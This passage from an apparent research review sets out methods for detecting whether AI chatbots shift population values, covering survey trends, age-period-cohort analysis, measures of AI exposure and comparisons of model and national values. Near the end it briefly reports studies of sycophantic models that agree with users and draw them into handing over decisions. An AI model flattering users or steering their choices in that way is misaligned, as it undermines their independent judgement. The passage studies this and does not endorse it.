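"Little movement" meant moving less than 0.13 units per decade. A unit is one SD of individual people's answers, averaged over the survey items, so 36 of the 40 countries moved at least about an eighth of an SD per decade, which is as large as the AI effect in the earlier example about independence. Some of this movement will be sampling error or the result of changes in how the surveys were run. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since only two countries would count as having little movement at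 0.10, but at least 12 would at 0.16. Even so, it would not be unusual for a country to have moved by an eighth of an SD since 2017.

All 20 unclear countries moved faster than the cut-off, but the surveys don't show clearly whether they moved in a straight line or changed direction, mainly because there were so few surveys. Twenty-six of the 40 countries had only three, which can show at most one change of direction. Larger samples would reduce the random error, but they could not reveal a rise and fall between two waves.

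This makes it hard to say where a country would have been without AI. Suppose its score for secular values was 0.10 in 2006, 0.30 in 2012 and 0.22 in 2018. The score rose by an average of 0.06 per wave, which would take it to 0.28 in 2024. If the latest fall of 0.08 continued instead, it would reach 0.14. If the 2024 survey then found 0.21, the score would be 0.07 below the first projection and 0.07 above the second, so an analyst could attribute a shift in either direction to AI. An analyst who chose the baseline after seeing the result could easily find the shift they expected.

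For a country like this, researchers should report the whole range of plausible baselines or use a survey with more rounds. The ESS has about ten rounds from before ChatGPT in countries that have taken part throughout. The ten steady countries are better candidates for forecasting from the WVS, though a trend that has been steady for three or four waves can still change.

Reversals are also fairly common. Of the 16 countries whose values moved and whose path was clear, six reversed direction, all of them years before ChatGPT came out. A reversal after 2022 is therefore only weak evidence of an AI effect.

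### Why a trend has three possible sources

Even a precise estimate of baseline drift doesn't show what is causing it. Sociologists distinguish three sources. Age effects come from getting older. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study in which people's values shifted in predictable ways over their lives. Period effects come from events that affect people of all ages at about the same time, such as a pandemic. Cohort effects are lasting differences between people born at different times, for instance because one generation was much more likely to go to university than the one before.

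AI could produce a period effect by changing everyone who uses it, or a cohort effect by changing mainly those who grow up with it. Researchers want to separate both from ageing and from generational change already under way. But a person's age and year of birth add up to the year of the survey (to within a year), so researchers cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two constant.

Suppose a survey measures the importance of independence among people aged 20, 30 and 40 and finds these averages:

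| Age | 2006 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Each age group scores 0.3 higher than the same age group ten years before. People who were 20 in 2006 went from 3.0 to 3.1 and then to 3.2 as they grew older. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Effect of being ten years older | Effect of the survey being ten years later | Effect of being born ten years later |
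|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| No period effect | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| No cohort effect | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |

All three fit every number in the survey table exactly. For example, people who were 40 in 2026 score 0.2 higher than people born in the same year scored in 2006, when they were 20. If there is no period effect, each decade of ageing added 0.1. If there is no cohort effect, ageing lowered the score by 0.4 while the changing times raised it by 0.6.

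Infinitely many other explanations fit equally well. Adding any number k to both the age and cohort effects, and subtracting k from the period effect, produces another one. The prediction for each person changes by k times their age, plus k times their year of birth, minus k times the year of the survey. This change is always zero because age and year of birth add up to the year of the survey.

A larger sample would not help, because the explanations make identical predictions. Winship and Fosse, in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, call the problem "unsolvable". Statistical software will still produce a single answer if the analyst adds a restriction, and some popular methods add one that users may not notice. According to Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, one such method, the hierarchical age-period-cohort model, generally sets the straight-line cohort trend close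 to zero. In the example, it would tend to favour the explanation without a cohort effect, even if that explanation were wrong. If AI were steadily making each new generation more independent, the model could attribute the change to something affecting all generations at once.

### What a bend in the trend can show

Researchers can produce a baseline without solving this problem. Fosse and Winship point out that a straight-line forecast is the same whichever explanation one chooses. In the example, all three predict that people aged 20 in 2036 will score 3.9. An analyst can fit trends to the data up to 2022, extend them, and check whether later data depart from them. Confusing age with cohort would not make the forecast wrong, but it could still be wrong if whatever was driving the trend stopped.

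Departures from a straight line can also be attributed to age, period or cohort more easily than the line itself. *APC curvature plots* (2019) calls this estimable, nonlinear part of each effect its curvature. Suppose that in 2026 every age group had scored 0.1 higher than in the table, so that scores rose by 0.3 between 2006 and 2016 and by 0.4 between 2016 and 2026. The period effect would now differ between the two decades:

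| Explanation | Period effect, 2006–2016 | Period effect, 2016–2026 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.1 |
| No straight-line period trend before 2016 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| No cohort effect | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.1 |

These data can't tell us how much the times changed people in either decade. But the change was 0.1 greater in the second decade whichever explanation is right, because changing k shifts the estimates for both decades by the same amount.

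This suits the study of AI, which spread quickly after a known date. If AI changed people of all ages, the period trend should bend soon after 2022. Surveys ten years apart could not date the bend precisely enough to separate AI's effect from that of the pandemic, which falls in the same decade, but surveys every year or two might. If AI's influence grew slowly over twenty years, however, the bend would be too gentle to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, and much of the effect would look like part of the straight-line trend.

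An effect concentrated among young people is harder to attribute. Suppose AI made only 20-year-olds more independent, so that they scored 3.7 in 2026 instead of the 3.6 in the original table, and all the other numbers stayed the same. The survey has no other data on people born in 2006 because they were too young to take part before. An analyst could attribute the extra 0.1 to an effect of AI on the young or to a lasting peculiarity of people born in 2006, and either explanation would fit the data perfectly. This case requires allowing period effects to differ by age, which makes the statistical problem worse. Winship and Fosse list such interactions among the unresolved issues.

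More frequent surveys would help with people who were already taking part before 2022. If the values of people born in 2000 followed one trend until 2022, then departed from it at the same time as those of people born in 1996, something probably happened to both groups around then. A difference that began in childhood should have been visible earlier. Researchers can't make this check for people who were 12 in 2022. For them, an AI effect may also be a cohort effect, since a cohort effect is the result of something that happened to people when they were young. The cause could have been chatbots, school closures or smartphones. To decide between these, researchers need to compare people of the same age who had different amounts of exposure to each.

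### Narrowing the range with assumptions

When the data allow infinitely many explanations, outside knowledge can exclude most of them. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) starts from two sums that can be calculated from the data. In the original survey table, the age and period effects add up to 0.1 per decade, which is how much people changed as they grew older. The cohort and period effects add up to 0.3, which is how much each age group's score rose from one survey to the next. Because the first sum is positive, the age and period effects cannot both be negative.

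Suppose earlier research suggests that, as people age, the value they place on independence either stays the same or falls by up to 0.1 per decade. The age effect then lies between −0.1 and 0. The age and period effects add up to 0.1, so the period effect must lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The cohort effect must also lie between 0.1 and 0.2. This one assumption about ageing is enough to establish that both the changing times and the arrival of new generations were making people value independence more, but not which mattered more.

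Knowing the direction of an effect can be enough for some purposes. If the analyst assumes only that independence does not grow with age, the period effect must be at least 0.1, with no upper limit. Researchers can also make assumptions about the shape of a curve. In a study of arrests for homicide among US men, Fosse and Winship assumed that rates rise with age until the early twenties and fall afterwards. This implied that the underlying period trend was downward, but the cohort trend could still have been upward or downward. They then assumed that the period effect did not fall steadily between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. Under both assumptions the cohort trend had to be downward, and they concluded that differences between generations were the main reason for the fall in violent crime.

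The second assumption was modest but changed the conclusion, and the arrest data could not confirm it. Data can sometimes rule out a set of assumptions, but one they don't rule out may still be wrong. For values, researchers should take their assumptions about ageing from studies done before generative AI spread, and commit to them before seeing the new data. They should also check that those studies didn't estimate age effects from a single survey, because the older people in one survey were also born earlier than the younger ones. In the example, 40-year-olds score 0.4 lower than 20-year-olds in every year, but that gap is entirely due to ageing only in the explanation without a cohort effect.

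### What following the same people adds

Fosse and Winship explain that panels have the same problem, even though they follow the same people as they grow older. Someone who was 20 in 2016 and 30 in 2026 has aged ten years and has also lived through that particular decade. In that time she may have started using a chatbot, finished her education, found a job and had a child. A panel that follows one generation therefore measures the sum of the age and period effects, which is 0.1 per decade in the example.

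With a panel that covers several generations, researchers can compare how much people's values changed between the ages of 20 and 30 in two groups: those who reached 30 in 2016 and those who reached it in 2026. Subtracting one change from the other removes the age effect, provided that growing from 20 to 30 affects people in much the same way in both decades. That may not hold if, for example, people now have children later. The remaining difference shows how much the period trend sped up or slowed down between the two decades. Repeated cross-sections can also reveal this, but in a panel, deaths, births and migration can't produce the difference, and a third wave can show whether it lasts.

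The most direct approach is to measure the suspected cause. Calendar year and year of birth only stand in for the things that happen to people, and researchers who have data on those things can use it instead. In an example about vocabulary among white American men, Fosse and Winship used years of education to help account for differences between generations. They found that generations still accounted for most of the change in scores, but warned that education could not be the whole explanation, since younger generations also watched more television and read fewer newspapers. Measuring only education would have overstated how much vocabulary was rising from one generation to the next.

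For AI, the equivalent would be to replace the year of the survey with a measure of how much AI each person has encountered. If everyone's exposure grew by the same amount each year, this measure would give the same information as the survey year, and the original problem would return. The method therefore works only if exposure differs between people of the same age in the same year.

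## Measuring how much AI each person is exposed to

Asking people whether they use AI gives different estimates of exposure depending on the question. Polls from the first five months of 2026 put the share of US adults who use it anywhere from 41% to 72%.

### Personal and ambient exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* borrows a distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the pollution in a city's air and personal exposure is the amount one resident takes in. For AI, personal exposure is a person's direct use of AI systems. Ambient exposure is contact with AI through feeds, institutions, texts and other people, whether or not the person uses AI.

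The framework divides a person's exposure to AI into access (devices, a connection and the skill to use them), the tools used, intensity of use, purpose, and dependency (how much the person relies on AI). Suppose Maria and Joan each use a chatbot for half an hour a day. Maria has it tidy spreadsheets, while Joan asks it whether to leave her husband and usually follows its advice. Their intensity of use is the same, but a study of values should count Joan as much more exposed because of her purpose and reliance.

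In a US survey of 1,163 adults, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Comparisons of users and non-users therefore need to account for education.

People who never open a chatbot may still have AI systems rank their news feeds, assess their insurance claims or advise their doctors. Not all of these matter for values. An automated decision on a claim can cost people money without exposing them to any view about how to live. Their values seem more likely to be influenced by a sister who passes on a chatbot's advice about marriage, or by AI-written text that they mistake for a person's opinion. Ranking algorithms were choosing what people saw long before 2022, so part of their effect is already in the baseline drift, and a study of generative AI should count exposure to them separately.

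Some people who don't use chatbots still read AI-written search summaries, and surveys give some idea of how many. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 10% weren't sure, and that 51% said they did not use chatbots. Because 60% and 51% add up to 111%, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot.

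Most ambient exposure is harder to ask about because people don't notice it. Pollution researchers solve this by putting monitors in different neighbourhoods. Researchers studying AI could measure a person's surroundings, such as how many of her colleagues use it or whether her children's school does. But an update to a popular model reaches people everywhere at once, so researchers may find few places with clearly less exposure.

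### Why polls disagree about who uses AI

Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether they "ever use" an AI chatbot, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, and 49% said yes. In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey of 1,505 adults for Elon University, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. The May figure should have been lower, because anyone who used one in the past week also uses one at least sometimes. Both surveys aimed to represent all US adults, and the gap of 16 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

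Other polls from the same months help explain it. SSRS's *Half of Americans Using AI Chat on Weekly Basis* (2026) and Ipsos (2026) also covered the past week. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Consumer Omnibus* (2026) covered the past year, and Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports how often people use AI in daily life.

| Survey | Month in 2026 | What it counted | Share of US adults |
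|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February | Ever use a chatbot | 49% |
| SSRS | February | Used an AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| Echelon Insights | February | Used AI in the past 12 months | 72% |
| Ipsos | March | Used an AI service in the past week | About 50% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May | Used a language model in the past week | 65% |
| Verasight | May | Use AI at least once a week | 41% |

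Timing may explain much of the gap. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) also reports 65% for May, up from 52% in February. If that growth is real, it accounts for 13 of the gap's 16 points. The SSRS survey has the same dates as Rainie and Anderson's poll, so the two may share interviews and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

But some of it may reflect what people count as use. Between the SSRS survey in February and Rainie and Anderson's in May, reported use of ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43%, and of Gemini from 26% to 38%. When Ipsos asked Gemini users how they had used it, 47% said they had seen an AI summary in an ordinary Google search, and 39% said they had typed a question into Gemini itself. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so it is unclear how many had seen only a summary. Those people might well say no if asked whether they ever use a chatbot.

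Changes in question wording also affect measured trends. Rainie and Anderson describe their 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the earlier survey, by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), asked whether people ever used a language model. In that survey, 27% used one several times a week or more and 25% used one less often. The share who used one in a typical week was probably between 27% and 52%, so the real rise was probably larger than 13 points. Pew's question changed too, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the old question and no to the new one.

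Surveys disagree even more about daily use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of adults used chatbots at least about once a day. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week how many days they had used it, and 16% of them said six or seven, which is about 8% of all adults. People may answer more carefully when they count days than when they describe a habit. An analyst who defined heavy users as daily users would find about three times as many in the first survey as in the second.

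What people use AI for matters more for values, and survey results on this depend just as much on how the question is worded. In Pew's data, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reported that 27% of adult internet users had used language models for at least one of several social or emotional purposes, including romantic chat and rehearsing situations they might face. YouGov's wording looks the most useful, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad may not think of it as emotional support.

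Asking about "AI" in general is even less informative. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, 28% of Americans told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day. By February 2026 this had risen only to 36%, even though half the population was using chatbots by then.

Gallup ran into the same problem when it prepared questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. When asked what AI meant to them, people mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. So Gallup defined AI by common uses, such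 as writing text and answering questions, and named tools that people in each country would know.

The interviews also showed that "daily" was too broad a top category. People who used AI once a day differed strongly from those who used it many times a day in how they used it and how they felt about it, so Gallup separated them. In Pew's survey, two-thirds of daily users used chatbots several times a day or more.

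Two features of Gallup's questions could cause errors when researchers combine its data with the World Values Survey. The examples in the questions differ between countries, so a longer or better-chosen list could make one country appear to use AI more. Gallup also skips the questions on use for people who have never heard of AI. This makes sense in an interview, but it would miss someone who talks to an assistant inside a messaging app without knowing that it is AI. In the US, 55% of Meta AI users told Ipsos that they had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

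### Checking reports against logs

People seem able to report whether they used AI for a recent task. In a field experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), allowing students to use AI raised the share who did so by 65.9 percentage points according to logs from ChatGPT accounts the researchers provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports. But the students reported drafting and editing text with AI less often than the logs showed.

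People may not notice when they use AI for small tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance. Participants were predicting their use rather than recalling it, but people who don't expect to use AI for such tasks may not remember doing so either.

People report least accurately the uses of AI that are most relevant to values. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask AI for a judgement or decision on a personal question. They distinguished eight roles a user can give a model, including deciding for the user, laying out options, judging whether someone behaved badly, and explaining how different people might see that behaviour. Fifty-two Americans ranked the roles by how often they used them, then uploaded their ChatGPT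 or Claude histories, and a language model classified about 140,000 of their messages.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role, when random guessing would have produced six or seven. Participants ranked asking AI to make a decision fourth, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked asking it to lay out considerations without judging second, but it was second to last in their histories. People described themselves as more independent than their messages suggested. The classifier also made mistakes, agreeing with experts on a little over 70% of messages in a separate test. But random mistakes would not obviously produce a gap in this direction.

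This was a small and unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the requirements, which included regular personal use of AI, and 52 finished. Other sources of data have different gaps:

| Source | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Users and non-users, and their values | Uses people forget, don't notice or don't want to admit |
| Device logs | When and how long someone used AI | Usually what they discussed, and use on other devices |
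| Donated chat histories | What people asked, when, and which model replied | Other systems, deleted chats and people unwilling to donate |
| Company data | Nearly everything on one company's system | Non-users and other companies' systems |

PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study that compared people's estimates of their AI use with their web browsing records and found only a moderate correlation. The records covered only the web, so someone who used a chatbot mainly through a phone app would have looked like a light user.

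Donated chat histories are more detailed, but donors are self-selected. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of the 2,884 ChatGPT users in an earlier study completed that study and donated their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that donors were more likely than other users of the chatbot service Character.AI to be single and to confide in chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for such differences, but only for characteristics they had measured.

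Companies have the most data, but only on people who use their products. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers to a short survey with their account records, so it didn't have to rely on their memory of how much they used it. Researchers could use data like these to compare heavy users with light ones, but not with non-users, because everyone who saw the survey was using ChatGPT. If most of the effect on values came in the first few weeks of use, heavy and light users might look alike even though both had changed. One company's records also leave out its users' activity on other companies' chatbots. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 41% of adults, or nearly two-thirds of chatbot users, used two or more chatbots.

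Companies publish more limited information. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 111 public documents from major developers and found that the documents rarely reported where and when people used AI, and often gave too little detail about their methods. In MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel says that no independent source exists to corroborate companies' reports. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users agreed to share. This makes outside checks easier but leaves out non-users.

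### What errors in exposure do to the result

Suppose that each extra hour of AI use a day raises the importance people place on independence by 0.10 SD. Researchers don't see true use. They see reported use, which is true use plus some error. If the error is random, the slope they find is

observed slope = true slope × reliability,

where reliability is the variance of true use divided by the variance of reported use. With a reliability of 0.6, the true slope of 0.10 appears as 0.06. This happens because the people who report an extra hour include some who merely overestimated. On average, they really use AI only 0.6 hours more than the people they are compared with, so their values differ by only 0.06 SD.

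A reliability of 0.6 may be too high. With random errors, reliability equals the square of the correlation between reported and true use, so 0.6 requires a correlation of about 0.77. If the correlation were 0.5, reliability would be 0.25 and the slope would appear as 0.025. However, comparing reports with incomplete logs makes the reports look less accurate than they are, because errors in the logs also lower the correlation.

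Researchers who know the reliability of their exposure measure can divide the observed slope by it to estimate the true slope. But this increases the margin of error in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the result more statistically significant.

Errors in reported use distort results more when researchers study changes in use. Suppose they ask about use in 2026 and 2028, each report has a reliability of 0.6, and the two reports have a correlation of 0.4. If the variance of each report is 1, the variance of true use is 0.6. The variance of the true change is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the variance of the reported change is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The reliability of the reported change is therefore only a third, and a true slope of 0.10 appears as 0.033. Comparisons with a survey wave from before ChatGPT largely avoid this problem, because almost everyone's use of chatbots was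 close to zero then and only the later report adds much error.

Errors that aren't random can bias the result in either direction. If everyone reported half their true use, the slope per reported hour would be 0.20, twice the true value. People who value independence may be the least willing to admit, even to themselves, that they let a chatbot decide things for them. In that case, people who reported relying heavily on AI would value independence less on average, even if AI had no effect. A larger sample would not remove this bias.

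### Why the same hours are not the same dose

Even a perfect count of the hours people spend using AI would leave out what they were exposed to. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. ChatGPT used different models in 2023 and 2026, and they may give different advice about the same dilemma. If a company makes its model more deferential between two survey waves, its users' exposure changes even if they keep using it the same way.

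Models also affect what people use them for. Cheng and colleagues studied sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with its users, by analysing about 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people. They found that models biased towards a particular perspective led people to ask for more judgements and decisions. In the 52 donated histories, the share of such requests rose steadily between late 2022 and August 2026. A hundred messages in 2026 may therefore amount to more exposure than a hundred in 2023.

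Personalization makes exposure to AI differ between people on the same day. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of 80 people's histories, examines how ChatGPT stores details from a conversation that may be useful in later ones. Two people who ask the same model whether to move closer to their parents may get different answers because of what they told it months earlier.

Much AI use may have little to do with values. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations. Most of it was practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. These conversations don't represent all users, and values also come up outside politics. What people discuss can also change while the amount of use stays the same. After the result of the 2024 US presidential election, Americans brought up politics about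 as often as before but expressed more opinions when they did.

A values survey should therefore record at least five things about each person's AI use:

| Item | Example | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT, free account | Ask |
| Version | The model that replied | Chat history, or release dates |
| Purpose | Advice about a career | Ask, and check against a history |
| Duration | 20 minutes on three days a week | Device log, or ask about the past week |
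| Whether values came up | Yes: ambition against time with family | Ask about a recent case, or classify messages |

Few people will know which version they used, but their exported chat histories record the time of each message and the model used, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which collected histories from 300 users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) obtained such files in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so the method also works outside rich countries, although the participants were paid online workers rather than a representative sample.

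Survey teams could ask everyone about the five items and invite a random part of the sample to donate their chat history. Following Cheng and colleagues, they could have a model label the messages and let participants share only the labels, so researchers never receive the conversations. The teams could then use the donors' histories to estimate how reliable the survey answers are. Many people will refuse to donate, so before using the estimate, the teams should check whether donors and non-donors differ in their values and reported AI use. They should also avoid applying it to groups in which hardly anyone donated.

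## Predicting the direction of an AI effect from the values models express

Exposure data show who uses AI and for what, but not in which direction it would shift their values. One hypothesis is that people come to share the values of the models they talk to. If so, a population's values should shift towards those the models express. This expected direction is the effect's directional signature. For example, if models express more support for independence and less for tradition than a country's people do, the country's values should shift towards independence and away from tradition, with the largest shifts among heavy AI users.

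AI could also change people's values without making them more like the values models express. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would strengthen the priorities its users already had, and one that lectured its users might push them away from the values it promoted. AI may therefore have changed a population's values even if they haven't moved towards those of the models.

### What to measure

Researchers use the phrase "a model's values" for at least three different measurements:

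| Measurement | How researchers obtain it | What it might predict |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers | Ask the model to rate how important independence is | Little, unless the model talks to users in the same way |
| Descriptions of a country | Ask the model how adults in Brazil would answer a survey | What users come to believe about other people |
| Values in conversation | Analyse the model's replies to real users | What users come to value |

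The test has to use the values that models express in conversation, because those are the ones users encounter. Many people ask a chatbot whether to move back home to look after a parent, but hardly anyone asks it to rate how much it values tradition on a scale from 1 to 6.

Questionnaires seem to be a poor substitute for measuring the values models express in everyday replies. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. They also calculated how likely each model was to produce each of 520 replies to real questions. They inferred which values the replies reflected from 681 people who had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had filled in a values questionnaire. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation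 of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the everyday replies was only about 0.3.

Models' questionnaire answers seem to differ from their everyday replies partly because models can recognise what an item is about and give a respectable answer. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models answered less consistently. Telling a model to play a person of a certain age or sex shifted its questionnaire answers much as real people's answers differ, but did not shift its everyday replies in that way. The mismatch also varied from model to model, so there is no simple correction.

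A model can express different values about the same situation depending on the question format. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open models respond to 5,144 situations by rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between pairs of them, and writing their own answers. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, consistently chose a different one in the paired comparisons, and wrote about legal options and safety. Across the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the median correlation between value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and paired choices, but only 0.43 for ratings and written answers. Some of that gap may come from the software that labels the written answers, since different labelling programs often disagreed about which value an answer mainly expressed.

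### How models describe countries

Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a population would answer the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. One prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", another named the country, and a third named the country and the year of a survey. The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the estimates and placed them on the same map as the 40 countries' real answers.

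Without a country's name, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24, and adding the year made almost no further difference. The remaining errors followed a pattern, shown here for the prompt that named only the country:

| Model | Error towards self-expression | Error towards secular values | Average lag behind latest survey |
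|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.04 | −0.05 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.09 | −0.05 | 6.0 years |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.00 | −0.05 | 4.5 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.12 | +0.07 | 4.7 years |

Three of the four models overstated how much countries value self-expression. Qwen also made countries look too secular, while the other three made them look slightly too traditional. The lag is the average time between a country's latest survey and whichever of its surveys best matched the model's estimate, across the 36 countries whose values had changed noticeably.

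Old information could explain why three models made countries look too traditional, because most countries had been growing more secular. It can't explain the tilt towards self-expression, since most countries had been moving that way too and old information should have made them look less focused on self-expression than they were.

These are errors in describing countries, not the models' own values. Even the prompt that named no country asked about other people. A model could overestimate how tolerant people in Thailand are without giving more tolerant advice. So Qwen's +0.12 is not a sound basis for predicting that its users will come to value self-expression more.

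The errors might help predict changes in norms, though, as the experiment in Riyadh suggests. Someone who asks a chatbot what most people in their country think about divorce may get an answer that is several years out of date or biased in one direction, and may act on it.

### What models express to users

The largest studies of real conversations come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement rather than just report facts. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to shape a reply, and used a language model to identify 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23% of the conversations, followed by transparency in 17%. Value surveys include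 questions about helping other people, but Huang and colleagues note that few frameworks of human values include analytical values such as logical coherence, so existing surveys can't test that part of Claude's profile.

Many of the less common values Claude expressed depended on the topic. It disproportionately stressed healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. A population that mostly asks about relationships therefore encounters different values from one that mostly asks about history.

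The values Claude expressed also depended on the user. Claude supported the user's values in 43% of the conversations and resisted them in 5%. When it was supportive, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. If this mirroring affects people, it may make ambitious users more ambitious and devout users more devout, and the population's average might not change.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares three Claude models across 20 languages, using 309,815 conversations. It reduces hundreds of values to four scales, such as one from warmth to rigour. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference to the user, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and detailed explanation. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. A prediction for India based only on English conversations could therefore be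 wrong for people who use Claude in Hindi.

None of these differences between models was large. The biggest average lean, Opus 4.7's towards caution, was 0.24 of the standard deviation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, did the labelling. The adjustments removed the influence of the task, the topic and the user's own values, which makes sense for comparing models. Anyone predicting an effect on a population would also want the unadjusted figures, because people's questions help determine which values they encounter.

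Studies of other companies' models have mostly relied on tests. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate on average only because their strong positions cancelled out. One model might be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another, so a prediction based on its average would miss both. The study's experiment also found no detectable persuasion when models discussed an issue without instructions to argue a side, so the positions a model expresses may not shift people's views.

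### The gap between models and people

To predict the direction of an AI effect, researchers need to compare the values a model expresses with the population's. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and models wrote for stories. The models' morals rarely expressed power as a value, but that alone doesn't predict a shift, because people in most cultures also rank power low. However, the models expressed power, achievement and pleasure-seeking even less often than people did, and security and benevolence more often. On this evidence, AI should move people away from self-enhancement.

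*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) would suggest the opposite. The study compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the ten Schwartz values. Larger commercial models were closest to a group of about 10% of respondents who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The shift that Rahman and colleagues observed after AI conversations was mostly towards self-enhancement, which fits this result but not the one from the story morals. But writing a moral for a story and answering a survey question both differ from giving personal advice, so neither study is a good basis for a prediction.

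Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that most models were farther from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. If the same is true of the values models express in conversation, AI should push most countries in similar directions. For example, if two countries are 0.2 units apart and a model is 0.8 units from both, the directions from the two countries to the model differ by only 14 degrees. AI's effect would then be hard to distinguish from that of any other influence moving the whole world the same way.

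The choice of scale can also create or remove a gap between a model's scores and a country's. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that each score on Hofstede's widely used questionnaire about national cultures includes a constant that the researcher chooses. The constant cancels out when researchers compare a country with its own past, provided they keep it the same, but not when they compare a model with published country scores. A different constant could therefore change the predicted direction of the AI effect.

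If researchers can't put people and models on exactly the same scale, they can make a more modest prediction about which values will gain or lose priority. They could rank the values that models express in advice and compare this ranking with the population's own.

### Testing the direction

When both are on the same scale, researchers can compare directions using the cosine of the angle between two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For movements a and b on a map with two axes,

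cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b).

Suppose a population starts at (0.1, 0.2) and the model it uses is at (0.3, 0.6). The vector from the population to the model is (0.2, 0.4). By the next survey, the population has moved by (0.02, 0.05). The numerator of the formula is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.024. The two vectors have lengths of about 0.447 and 0.054, so the cosine is about 0.997. The population has moved almost straight towards the model, and a movement in a random direction would be this closely aligned less than 3% of the time.

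But suppose the population was already moving by (0.02, 0.04) between surveys before AI arrived. Subtracting this baseline drift leaves an excess of only (0, 0.01):

| | Movement | Cosine with the direction to the model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change | (0.02, 0.05) | 0.997 | 12% |
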